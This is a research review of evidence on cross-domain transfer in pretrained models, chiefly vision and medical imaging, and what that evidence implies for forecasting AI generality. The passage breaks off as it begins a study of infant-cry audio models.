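# What evidence on cross-domain transfer implies for forecasting the generality of AI systems

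## What do transfer and generality mean, and how are they measured?

Forecasters often use an AI system's results in tested fields to predict its performance in untested ones. When a new model improves sharply at programming and mathematics, for example, they must judge what that implies for crop disease or maritime law. That judgement depends on the model's transfer and generality. Transfer is the use of what a model learned from one kind of data or task to do better at another. Generality is the range of tasks and conditions that a system handles, including some outside its training. Researchers have measured transfer most carefully in computer vision, where they can train a model on one kind of picture and count its errors on another. Much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

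### A running example and its terms

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested how well a model trained on ordinary photographs works on medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and tissue slides. The model, DINOv3, learned from 1.7 billion unlabeled images.

A domain is a kind of data or a field of work, so photographs are one domain and CT scans another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a domain as a pair {X, P(X)}, where X is the space of possible inputs and P(X) is the probability of meeting each of them. Two hospitals with different scanners may share X, since both produce grids of grey values, but differ in P(X). The survey defines a task as a pair {Y, f}, where Y is the set of possible labels and f is the rule that links an input to its label. *Factors of Influence for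 Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) uses a more practical definition of a task, a task type plus a dataset, so outlining objects in street scenes and outlining them in aerial images count as separate tasks. The source is the domain or task on which a model was trained or scored, and the target is the one to which people then apply the model.

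Pretraining means training a model on a large, broad dataset before any specific use. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on data from the target task. In the method Mensink and colleagues describe, the engineer copies the weights of the pretrained network's main body, attaches a new output layer with random weights, trains on the target data and tests the network on target images held back from training. According to *Transfusion* (2019), this was standard practice in medical imaging by 2019, with pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled web images.

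A linear probe is a test that requires less computation. The researcher freezes the pretrained model and trains only a simple classifier on its internal features, so the score mostly reflects what those features already contain. Liu and colleagues used one for CT scans. According to *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), fitting only the last layer also reduces the risk of overfitting, a known cause of overconfident predictions, and remains possible when developers of medical models release the features but withhold the weights, as some do.

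Probes can understate what a model could do after a little more training. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to outline polyps and tumours in medical images. They compared seven degrees of adaptation, from training 385 parameters with the model frozen to training all 22 million. For polyps and breast tumours, training just 0.24 per cent of the parameters produced most of the available improvement. A poor probe score on an unfamiliar domain is therefore weak evidence that the model is useless there.

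### Level, gain and slope

Three different quantities go by the name of transfer, and a forecast can go wrong by swapping one for another.

The level is the model's score on the target. Whether a hospital can use the model depends on the level and on the hospital's own standard for what is good enough.

The transfer gain is how much better the pretrained model does than a stated baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / baseline

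The sign of a measured transfer gain can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model pretrained on photographs scores 77 on a set of scans, the same network trained from scratch on scans alone scores 70, and a specialist model scores 80. The pretrained model's gain is 7/70, or +10%, against the network trained from scratch, and −3/80, or −3.75%, against the specialist. The −3.75% is not negative transfer, which means a worse result because of the source training, since pretraining raised the network's score from 70 to 77.

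*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to prostate scans and lists possible baselines, including the same network with random weights, the pretrained network before fine-tuning, the same network trained from scratch on the target, and a specialist. Almost anything beats random weights, so a large gain over that baseline means little. Training from scratch is the right baseline for a researcher who wants to know what pretraining contributed, while a hospital deciding what to install should care more about the comparison with the specialist.

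Real results can look much like the invented ones. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained models to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-step scale. A compact network pretrained on ImageNet graded 69.61% of the images correctly, compared with 55.58% for the same network trained from scratch and 71.15% for RETFound, a specialist model pretrained on retinal images. By the formula above, the ImageNet model shows a 25% gain over the network trained from scratch and a 2% loss relative to RETFound. RETFound has eleven times as many parameters, so the second comparison mixes the effects of its data and its size. The researchers also used a single random seed, which matters little for the 14-point gap but more for the 1.5-point gap.

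The ranking of domains by percentage gain may depend on how the gain is calculated. Isztl and colleagues also trained a standard vision transformer, a common type of image network, with and without ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy from 41.77% to 65.76% on retinopathy and from 88.04% to 96.86% on a different kind of retinal scan with eight disease categories. The relative gains in accuracy are 57% and 10%, which makes pretraining look far more valuable for retinopathy. But pretraining removed 41% of the errors on retinopathy and 74% on the other scans. Both calculations are valid, so a forecaster who compares gains across domains has to use the same one throughout.

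The zero point of the scale matters too. On CT scans, Liu and colleagues' best probe of DINOv3 scored 0.798 on a measure where guessing earns 0.5, and CT-CLIP, a model pretrained on CT scans, scored 0.731. The formula gives a gain of 9%. Measured from the level of guessing, the gain is 29%. (CT-CLIP had only about 50,000 examples to learn from, so it was not a very demanding rival.)

The transfer slope is the number of points by which the target score rises, across a group of models, for each point gained on the source benchmark. If one model beats another by 10 points on photographs and by 1 point on scans, the slope between them is 0.1. With many models, researchers plot each model's source and target scores and fit a line. Forecasters need this quantity more than the other two because they typically know that next year's model will do better on the source and want to know how much of the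 improvement will carry over to other tasks.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, did this for 19 image networks and six practical tasks, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the networks above 70% on ImageNet, the slope was 0.29 for sorting microscope images of proteins and 0.01 for grading retinopathy. So pretraining on photographs can raise accuracy in grading this disease by 14 points, as Isztl and colleagues found, even though better scores on photographs bring almost no improvement. The two studies use different datasets and scoring rules, but their results are compatible, because an old network and a new one may both benefit from pretraining by about the same amount.

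A slope can also be flat because the target dataset leaves little room for improvement. Fang and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which a mediocre model already reaches 99%. To rule this out, they chose several targets from public competitions, where they could check whether carefully tuned entries had scored higher than their own networks. If so, better scores were possible, but progress on ImageNet had not led to them.

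### With and without adaptation

Machine-learning researchers use "transfer" for cases where a model learns from some data from the target domain. Often a model gets no target data, as when a developer releases it and users apply it to data unlike anything in its training. The difference between the training data and the users' data is a distribution shift, and doing well despite it is generalisation without adaptation. Two surveys, *Domain Generalization* (2021) and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), both make access to target data the dividing line. Some cases fall in between, such as domain adaptation, which may use unlabelled target data. Fang and colleagues add that tests without adaptation usually keep the same categories in source and target, since a model cannot name a category it has never had the chance to learn, whereas transfer usually involves new ones.

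Results differ a good deal depending on whether a model is tested on shifted data or on a new task. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, without adapting them. The two were strongly correlated across many models and several kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, though the correlation was weaker in some cases, such as a set of tissue slides. Fang and colleagues describe their main finding as the opposite: a better ImageNet score often brought no improvement on a new task, even after fine-tuning. A forecaster who applies the correlation found on shifted data to new tasks will expect too much improvement.

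Kutlusan and Li studied both situations. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on breast ultrasound images from one source and trained a conventional network, a U-Net, from scratch on the same images. They then tested both models, without further training, on held-out images from that source and on images from two other institutions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the model's outline of a tumour and the expert's.

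| Origin of the test images | Adapted DINOv2 | U-Net from scratch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 0.8029 | 0.8177 | −1.8% |
| Another institution (BrEaST) | 0.7133 | 0.6545 | +9.0% |
| Another institution (BUS-UCLM) | 0.7046 | 0.6320 | +11.5% |

The adapted model scored 0.09 or 0.10 lower at the other institutions than at the training source, but the U-Net's score fell further, so the adapted model went from slightly behind the U-Net to clearly ahead. The small deficit at the training source is doubtful, because it comes from 54 images and one run of each model and is barely larger than the difference of up to 0.013 that Kutlusan and Li saw between two runs of an identical configuration. The advantage at the other institutions is several times that size. Testing only at the training source would have missed it and made both models look more accurate than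 they were elsewhere.

### Spillover and parallel progress

Spillover is improvement in one domain caused by training or progress in another. Suppose that language models' scores in both programming and law rise over a year. Training on programs may have made the models better at legal reasoning, which would be spillover. Or developers may have bought legal data and hired lawyers to grade answers, so that separate work improved each skill. The slope of law scores against programming scores could be the same in both cases, and so could the general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in many models' scores on many benchmarks.

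Spillover would improve performance even in fields nobody has worked on, whereas parallel effort would not. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can take two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and compare how both perform on law. Score tables for released models cannot separate them, because developers change many things between releases and disclose only some of the changes.

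The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, favours the explanation by parallel effort. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and answers can be checked exactly. Gathering that knowledge and building the checks costs money, so progress goes where companies invest. The argument rests on the observed pattern of progress, not on a controlled experiment. The paper also reports that in a test on the foundation's earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 model correctly matched numbers to colours under the puzzles' convention, although the prompt mentioned neither the convention nor the name of the test. The foundation infers that material from the puzzles was well represented in the model's training. If so, some of the rise in scores on these supposedly unfamiliar puzzles came from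 practice on them.

### What generality means

Published definitions of generality divide roughly into those about what a system can do and those about what it can learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, and also by scope, from "anything" down to the important things that humans can do.

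The more familiar meaning of generality is breadth of tasks. The "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance (as worded in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gives breadth a score. It takes ten cognitive abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, weights each at 10%, and sets the full score at the proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10 points out of 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, but long-term storage of new memories stayed at 0, retrieval from long-term memory at 4, and speed at 3. A forecaster who extrapolated only the total would have missed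 the lack of progress on those last three abilities.

A breadth score adds up a system's levels but doesn't show how the system reached them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to meeting such a definition without having what it was meant to capture. Forecasts then face the problem of parallel progress again, since ten separate efforts and one broad ability can earn the same score.

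The other meaning is efficiency in learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation required. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. The ARC-AGI-3 test applies the same idea by presenting small games without instructions and comparing the number of actions a player needs to solve them with a human baseline. A system that tries moves blindly until one works therefore scores poorly, even if it finishes the game.

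*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also points out a weakness in definitions based on learning. A system with sufficiently broad pretraining can appear to learn a task that it has in effect already seen. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and similar systems, treats generality as always relative to a stated scope, performance standard and resource budget. That seems the most usable definition for forecasting, because researchers can fix all three before measuring.

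The relevant measure of breadth is the level of performance on many targets, with the pass mark set in advance. The relevant measure of efficiency in learning is the gain when target data are scarce. Kutlusan and Li found that the pretrained model's advantage grew as they cut the number of training images, most clearly for polyps, and a test with plentiful data would have hidden much of that. The slope measures neither kind of generality. A system could be broad even if its successors' gains on the usual benchmarks did not carry over to other fields, or narrow even if each gain carried over to several neighbouring fields.

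## When does pretraining help a vision model on new kinds of images?

A vision model pretrained on ImageNet nearly always beats the same network started from random weights. Mensink and colleagues, in the largest early study, found this in every comparison they ran. Even when the model trained on all of the target's labelled images, starting from ImageNet improved its scores by 5% to 46%. Whether a developer can do better still depends on the pretraining data and training task, and a poor choice can leave the model worse off than ImageNet alone.

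### An early map of what transfers where

Mensink and colleagues ran over 2,000 experiments on 20 datasets from seven image domains: consumer photos, driving, indoor scenes, aerial images, underwater images, close-ups and computer-generated scenes. The experiments covered semantic segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), object detection (drawing boxes around objects), keypoint detection (finding the joints of people or dogs) and depth estimation (judging how far away each surface is). They left out CT, lidar and other sensors, so their results cover transfer between kinds of colour image but not from photographs to scans.

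In each experiment, the researchers pretrained a network on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on a source task, such as segmenting street scenes, and then fine-tuned it again on the target. For comparison, they skipped the source task. A transfer gain in this study therefore measures what the source task added to ImageNet pretraining.

A change of more than 2% in either direction counted as a gain or a loss. With small target sets, usually 150 labelled images, 21% of 509 source-target pairs gained and 56% lost. With the full target sets, 14% of 382 pairs gained and 41% lost. An extra source picked at random was thus more likely to hurt than to help, though a model that lost by this measure could still be far ahead of one trained from scratch. With small target sets, however, the best available source brought a gain on 85% of the 27 target tasks, and a gain of over 10% on 67% of them. These figures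 are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers identified the best source by its score on the target.

The study concludes that most targets have some source that beats ImageNet alone, and that image domain matters more than the other factors tested. The source should include the target's domain, and a source whose domain is much broader than the target's does little harm. It also concludes that training on one type of task can help with another, but that success depends heavily on which two. Among datasets from the same domain, for example, object-detection sources helped keypoint detection in both experiments, while keypoint sources hurt segmentation in all three.

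The advice to choose a source that includes the target, however broad it is, matters most for forecasting, because developers now pretrain on very broad collections. It rests on a measure of distance between two sets of images:

D(T|S) = (1/|T|) Σ_t min_s d(f_t, f_s)

Here f_t and f_s are the features of a target image and a source image, each a list of 720 numbers from a segmentation network, and d is the straight-line distance between them. The measure is the average distance from a target image to its closest source image, taken over 1,000 target images. It is asymmetric. Consumer photos include streets and rooms, so nearly every driving image has a close neighbour among them, but a driving dataset has nothing close to a photo of a birthday cake. Transfer followed the same pattern. Consumer photos helped with driving and indoor targets, but no driving or indoor source helped with a consumer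 target.

To test whether pretraining helps because the source includes images like the target's, Mensink and colleagues capped every source at 1,500 images and compared four measures of distance. They scored each measure on how well its ranking of the sources matched the actual gains, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. The distance from each target image to its nearest source image scored 0.42, while the distance from each source image to its nearest target image scored 0.06. A measure of the overall overlap between the two sets scored 0.20. So it mattered a good deal whether the source had images like the target's, and hardly at all whether it also had many unlike them.

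Much of the apparent benefit of a large source dataset also came from the variety of images it covered. Among pairs with the same domain and task type, pretraining helped in 60% of cases when the source was the larger dataset and 5% when it was the smaller. But large datasets also tend to be more varied, and most of the patterns remained when the researchers equalised the sizes. For example, a dataset of street scenes from every inhabited continent was still a better source for other driving datasets than those from India, the United States or Germany.

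Pretraining a segmentation model on all the domains at once helped with every target tested, but in 7 of 10 cases, pretraining on the largest single source dataset from the target's own domain did better by more than 2%.

### Newer tests of domain coverage

Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, tested the same kind of chain with chest X-rays as the target. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A small vision transformer trained from scratch scored 0.648, and ImageNet pretraining raised that to 0.778. Krones then inserted a further pretraining stage on 100,000 medical images. Chest X-rays from another hospital raised the score to 0.804, retinal scans left it about the same at 0.773, and chest CT lowered it to 0.761. Repeated runs differed by far less than the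 gap between the X-ray and CT results.

Chest CT shows the same organs as a chest X-ray, so sharing a subject was not enough, and the images also had to look alike. Without an ImageNet stage, the retinal scans raised the network's score from 0.648 to 0.774, but they gave no further improvement once it had learned from photographs.

In three-dimensional radiology, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources and tested them on 108 tasks. Most of these tasks ask the model to outline an organ or a tumour, and the usual measure is the Dice score:

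Dice = 2 × (voxels both mark) / (voxels the model marks + voxels the expert marks)

A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel. If an expert marks 100 voxels as tumour and the model marks 80, 72 of which the expert also marked, the score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 80 points out of 100.

The convolutional version of nnFoundation beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 Dice points across 34 segmentation datasets. nnU-Net is a demanding baseline because it designs a network for each dataset and then trains it from scratch. None of the seven rival pretrained models beat nnU-Net, although several had looked competitive in narrower tests. All seven were pretrained on fewer scans than nnFoundation, and most on CT alone.

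nnFoundation's wider coverage may not explain its lead, because it also led on CT tasks considered separately, where the rivals' data matched the target. Harsy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether scale, diversity, the mix of scan types or careful selection of the data produced the gains. Finding out would have required retraining the models many times.

One of their examples also shows that a poorly designed network can hide the value of pretraining. On a set of pancreas scans with unusually thick slices, a network of fixed shape scored 56.5 points from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining. A network shaped to fit the scans scored 63.7 from scratch. The pretrained network came out ahead, at 67.0, only after the researchers reshaped it in the same way.

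### Closeness of domain against amount of data

Broad coverage usually comes with a large amount of data, but DINOv3 offers a way to study them separately because its developers released versions trained on different images. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares a version trained on 1.69 billion web images with one trained on 493 million satellite images. Both have the same design and about 300 million parameters. The researchers chose the satellite version because rivers and roads resemble blood vessels. They froze both networks, trained a small output layer on top of each, and tested them on five kinds of eye scan.

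The satellite version did better in most of the comparisons, with less than a third of the data. It scored 42.5 Dice points against 37.3 at outlining bleeding in wide-field retinal images, and 60.2 against 56.1 at outlining capillaries. It also scored higher overall on lesions in ordinary retinal photographs than two specialist models trained on eye images (48.0 against 43.2 and 42.4). But the web-image version was better at outlining the optic disc, on three of five lesion types in cross-sectional scans, and at grading disease from those scans (86.2% correct against 83.9%). The two tied on one set of vessel images.

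Budimir and colleagues suggest that closeness of domain may matter more than the number of images. Their results show that more images don't guarantee better transfer. The evidence for closeness is weaker, because they judged it by eye and never measured the distance between satellite images and eye scans. Resemblance to rivers also doesn't explain one of their clearest results. The network pretrained on satellite images performed best on all eight layers of the retina seen in cross-section, which look like stacked bands rather than branching channels. They also trained only an output layer, so full fine-tuning could change the ranking.

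Results from Earth observation models are harder to reconcile with the coverage rule. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network design on seven sets of 700,000 satellite images, one set from each of six continents and one spread evenly over all six. They then tested the models on images from around the world. The model trained only on Europe beat the one trained on all six continents on every global test, scoring 33% against 23% on scene classification. It also beat the South American and Oceanian models on images of their own continents. Only the North American model beat the European model on images of its own continent.

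This contradicts Mensink and colleagues if domain means continent, but continent may be a poor proxy for what the images look like. Across ten pretraining sets, Kaur and colleagues found that performance correlated more strongly with the variety of pixel values within each image (0.84) than with the spread over continents (0.42). Of the four sets they illustrate, images from Africa had the least variety and images from Europe the most. Ten datasets is a small sample, and nobody has used the nearest-neighbour distance to check whether the European images cover the others. For now, the result suggests that a geographic or subject label can be a bad guide to coverage.

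### Matching the pretraining exercise to the task

Models also differ in their pretraining objective, the task they are trained to do. A reconstruction objective trains the model to fill in hidden patches of an image, which rewards attention to local texture. A contrastive objective trains it to give similar features to images or patches that belong together and different features to those that don't, which rewards telling one kind of thing from another.

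In a side experiment, Mensink and colleagues pretrained a network with a contrastive method on ImageNet and then on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The COCO stage slightly improved classification of COCO images but worsened segmentation on every dataset, including COCO. On COCO, the pretraining images matched the target domain as closely as possible, so the likely cause is the contrastive objective.

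Huang and colleagues, at University College London, tried to measure the match directly on prostate MRI. They used two pretrained models: ProFound, which learned by reconstruction from about 5,000 examinations, and ProViCNet, which learned by a contrastive method from 4,401 patients whose lesions were marked according to biopsy results. They adapted both to five tasks: scoring how suspicious a scan looks, outlining lesions, sharpening a coarse scan, correcting distortion, and predicting one type of MRI image from another.

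For each task they compared the model's features on the same images before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, treats the two sets of features as clouds of points:

MMD² = (average similarity within the first cloud) + (average similarity within the second cloud) − 2 × (average similarity between the clouds)

The measure equals zero when the clouds coincide and grows as they separate. A small value means that fine-tuning barely had to change the features, which the researchers take as a sign that pretraining suited the task.

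The two models came out nearly opposite. For ProFound, the distance was 0.0057 for correcting distortion and 0.8034 for scoring suspicion. For ProViCNet, it was 0.0049 for outlining lesions and 0.7811 for correcting distortion. For both models, tasks with smaller distances brought larger gains over a specialist network, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. Fine-tuning also took only 31% to 72% of the computing time of training from scratch, and the saving was greatest where ProFound's features moved least. (The paper prints the time ratios as "0.72%" and so on, but they are fractions: 9.9 hours of processor time against 13.8 is 72%.)

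This evidence is suggestive at best. Each correlation is based on five tasks, and the two models differ in network design and training data as well as in objective, so the objective may not explain the contrast. The paper's reported gains are also inconsistent. For ProFound, it reports gains of 21.23% for scoring suspicion and 8.99% for outlining lesions, and calls both limited. For ProViCNet, it reports the same two figures with the tasks swapped, and calls them the largest. At least one pair is almost certainly a mistake, probably ProFound's, since 21.23% would exceed the 20.72% that the paper gives as one of that model's highest gains. The paper also describes ProFound's encoder, the part that produces the features, as frozen during fine-tuning. The features could not have changed if the encoder was frozen, so the description is incomplete or wrong.

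Even if these problems were resolved, the distance could not serve as a forecast, because researchers can compute it only after fine-tuning the model on the target, when they can simply test the model. They can compute the nearest-neighbour distance before fine-tuning, since it requires only unlabelled images from both domains.

Harsy and colleagues offer firmer evidence that the objective matters, because they varied fewer things. Their convolutional model, pretrained by reconstruction, did better than training from scratch at outlining but worse at classification, with the same data, network and objective in both cases. Their transformer, also pretrained by reconstruction, gained 8.3 AUC points (on a scale of 100) at classification, so a reconstruction objective does not rule out good classification. Whether pretraining helps seems to depend on the objective, the task and the type of network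 together, which makes it hard to state a simple rule in advance.

### The amount of labelled target data

Pretraining should help most when labelled target images are scarce, because a model with plenty of them can learn what it needs from them directly. The image studies mostly support this. Harsy and colleagues trained on 10, 20, 40 or 100 labelled scans from each of six datasets, repeating each run with three random selections. Pretraining raised Dice scores by an average of 3 points with 10 scans, and its advantage was largest with the smallest sets. Outside research institutes and companies that tried the models on their own data also saw the largest gains where labels were few, although results varied more from site to site.

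In the experiments of Mensink and colleagues, only 43% of the source-target pairs that gained with a small target set still gained with the full one. Every pair that lost with the small set either still lost with the full set or showed no difference. Developers can therefore label a small sample, try several sources on it, and discard those that hurt performance.

Pretraining can still affect performance when labels are plentiful. When Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned their satellite models on 5,000 labelled images, the best starting point, pretraining on Europe, beat the worst, no pretraining, by 44 percentage points. With 700,000 labelled images, as many as the model had seen in pretraining, the best and worst starting points still differed by more than 10 points.

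Outside vision, pretraining does not always help most when labels are scarce, as two studies of models pretrained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) show. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) reports that, across ten models, the average gain from pretraining rose from 0.4% to 8.2% as the labelled data grew from 2% of the available amount to all of it. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports a nearly constant average gain, 0.063 at 32 labels per class and 0.070 at the full amount, with most of the benefit in sleep and clinical tasks. One possible explanation is that a few labels are enough only when the pretrained features already contain what the task requires, and that EEG features often don't. Neither result proves this, but both give forecasters reason not to assume large gains from a handful of examples in a domain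 where nobody has measured them.

### The conditions together

The early experiments allow a rough comparison of domain coverage, matched objective and scarce labels within a single study, if we use the source's task type as a proxy for its objective. The table gives the share of source-target pairs in which, by Mensink and colleagues' count, the extra source improved or worsened results by more than 2% compared with ImageNet pretraining alone.

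| Source and target share | Gained, few labels | Lost, few labels | Gained, all labels | Lost, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and task type | 69% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| Domain only | 43% | 37% | 22% | 39% |
| Task type only | 14% | 55% | 8% | 43% |
| Neither | 5% | 79% | 7% | 64% |

Under the most favourable conditions, 69% of pairs gained. Supplying all the labels cut that to 33% and changing the task type cut it to 43%, but changing the domain cut it to 14%. Some of these figures rest on few pairs (the "domain only" row has 18 with all labels), and the networks are old, but the ordering agrees with the later X-ray result. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to domain coverage, judged by how the images look rather than by where they were taken or what they show. A matched objective deserves less weight, since the medical studies show that its effect changes with the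 type of network. On the images tested so far, scarce labels favour pretraining, provided that the source is a good one. Where source and target shared neither domain nor task type, a larger share of pairs lost with few labels than with all of them.

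## When does pretraining fail to help, or make results worse?

When a pretrained model scores badly in a new domain, its source training may have harmed it or added nothing. The difference matters to a forecaster because a general model that gains nothing in a domain can still match a model trained only on that domain's data, while a harmed model does worse. Many reports of "negative transfer" don't separate the two cases.

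### The definition and its rivals

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave a formal definition. Let A be a training procedure, S the source data, T the target data and R the model's expected error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the procedure gets no source data. Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. If a model makes 12 errors per hundred images with the source data and 10 without them, the gap is 2 points.

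Wang and colleagues compare the same procedure with and without source data. They reject a comparison with the best procedure that uses only target data, since the transferred model might then lose because of its method rather than its source data. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) makes the kind of comparison they reject. Its baseline is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear relationships, tuned so that no method without source data could beat it under the study's assumptions.

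Whether pretraining hurts also depends on the amount of labelled target data. A model trained on the target alone improves as labels accumulate, so even a slightly different source can then make results worse. But more labels also help a good procedure identify which parts of the source apply. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) points out that without any labels, researchers cannot calculate the performance gap between a model that uses the source and one trained on the target alone.

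### Early doubts about ImageNet

In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that pretraining on ImageNet often sped up training without improving the final result. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained an object detector on the 118,000 training images of COCO, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3. Giving the detector trained from scratch more steps is fairer than it may sound, because ImageNet pretraining itself typically takes a hundred passes through more than a million images.

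*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) also found that pretrained and randomly started networks reached similar final accuracy on photographs of cars and aircraft. Across all the study's datasets, the pretrained networks needed an average of 26 passes through the data to come close to their best results, and the randomly started ones needed 444.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu and colleagues tested ImageNet pretraining on medical images. With about 200,000 retinal photographs, it raised a standard network's AUC for detecting diabetic retinopathy from 96.4% to 96.7%, and did not help most of the smaller networks they designed. On chest X-rays it helped with some diseases and not others. With only 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining improved the standard network from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller network reached 93.6% without pretraining. So much of the apparent benefit of pretraining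 came from choosing a network too large for the data.

Later results were more favourable to pretraining. *HistoTransfer* (2021) cites a study of chest X-rays in which ImageNet pretraining significantly improved performance, and Isztl and colleagues found a 14-point gain in accuracy at grading retinopathy. The task may partly explain the difference from *Transfusion*, since Raghu and colleagues scored a yes-or-no question and Isztl and colleagues scored a five-step grade.

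*Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020), an early study, found harm in Wang and colleagues' sense. It tested object detectors on COCO with strong data augmentation, which alters the training images to create more varied examples. ImageNet pretraining lowered average precision by 1.0 point compared with random weights. But the same ImageNet images raised it by at least 1.3 points when the researchers discarded their labels and used them for self-training, in which a model trained on COCO supplies new labels. The harm therefore came from how the researchers used the images, which supports defining negative transfer separately for each procedure.

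### DINOv3 on medical images

The early critics studied pretraining sets much smaller than DINOv3's 1.7 billion images. Liu and colleagues tested DINOv3 on many kinds of medical image. They froze three versions (Small, Base and Large), trained small output layers for each task, and compared the results with other models' results. The table gives figures from the January 2026 revision of their paper. In the electron microscopy row, the score measures how much the model's division of an image into cells differs from an expert's, so lower is better.

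| Images and task | Measure | Best DINOv3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | AUC | 0.787 (Large) | 0.777 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 0.871 (Large) | 0.883 |
| CT, 18 abnormalities | AUC | 0.798 (Base) | 0.731 |
| CT and MRI, outlining organs and tumours | Dice | 73.7 (Base) | 81.4 |
| Lymph-node slides, finding tumours | AUC | 0.840 (Small) | 0.965 |
| Electron microscopy, separating neurons | Error | 1.78 (Large) | 0.57 |
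| PET with CT, tumours in the whole body | Dice | 14.5 (Base) | 62.5 |
| PET with CT, head and neck tumours | Dice | 40.1 (Small) | 55.9 |

On X-rays, DINOv3 roughly matched BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on 15 million medical images from research articles. It was clearly ahead at classifying CT scans, against weaker competition. At outlining organs and tumours, nnU-Net beat it on all ten tasks, by between 2.7 points for lungs and 12.1 for brains and livers. (The 73.7 in the table is the mean of the ten task scores. The paper prints 71.3, which does not match them.)

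Results could differ sharply even within one dataset. On images from inside the digestive tract, DINOv3 outlined polyps better than any specialist model, with a Dice score of 93.9 against 86.3 for the best specialist. On regions that doctors had marked as suspicious, DINOv3's best score was 43.8, against 82.6 for a specialist model.

DINOv3 did worst on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET. On the slides it only matched ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on ImageNet, which scored 0.842, despite having been pretrained on more than a thousand times as many images. In electron microscopy, the Large version made three to five times the error of the best rival, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues describe the errors of all three versions as an order of magnitude worse than those of established methods, which is roughly right for Small but too strong for Large. On PET, which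 shows where the body is using sugar, DINOv3 missed most tumours or marked large areas of healthy tissue as tumour. Given only the CT scans, it scored zero.

Larger versions of the model were not reliably better. Small scored higher than Base on the lymph-node slides (0.840 against 0.805), and Base scored higher than Large on CT classification (0.798 against 0.791). Electron microscopy was an exception, with error falling by more than half from Small to Large on every dataset, though Large was still far behind the specialist methods. Higher image resolution didn't reliably help either. On the 14-disease X-ray task, every version did best at 512 pixels a side and worse at higher resolutions.

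Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned to recognise shapes and structures from web photographs. That would help with X-rays and CT, where disease often changes a structure's shape, but not with the fine texture of tissue or the chemical activity that PET records. They did not test this explanation.

None of these weak results shows negative transfer, because Liu and colleagues never trained the same networks without pretraining. They also kept the pretrained part frozen, so we don't know whether fine-tuning would have closed the gaps. Kutlusan and Li got gains from lightly fine-tuning DINOv2, which is a reason to expect some improvement.

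### An audit of infant cries

In one study of audio models, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) used public collections of recordings of crying babies, labeled with descriptions such as "hungry" or "in pain". Three collections were large enough for the main test, which gives six ordered pairs of a source and a different target. Wu trained a simple classifier on each of five representations of the sounds, four from frozen pretrained models and one from handcrafted measurements, which made 30 combinations of pair and representation.

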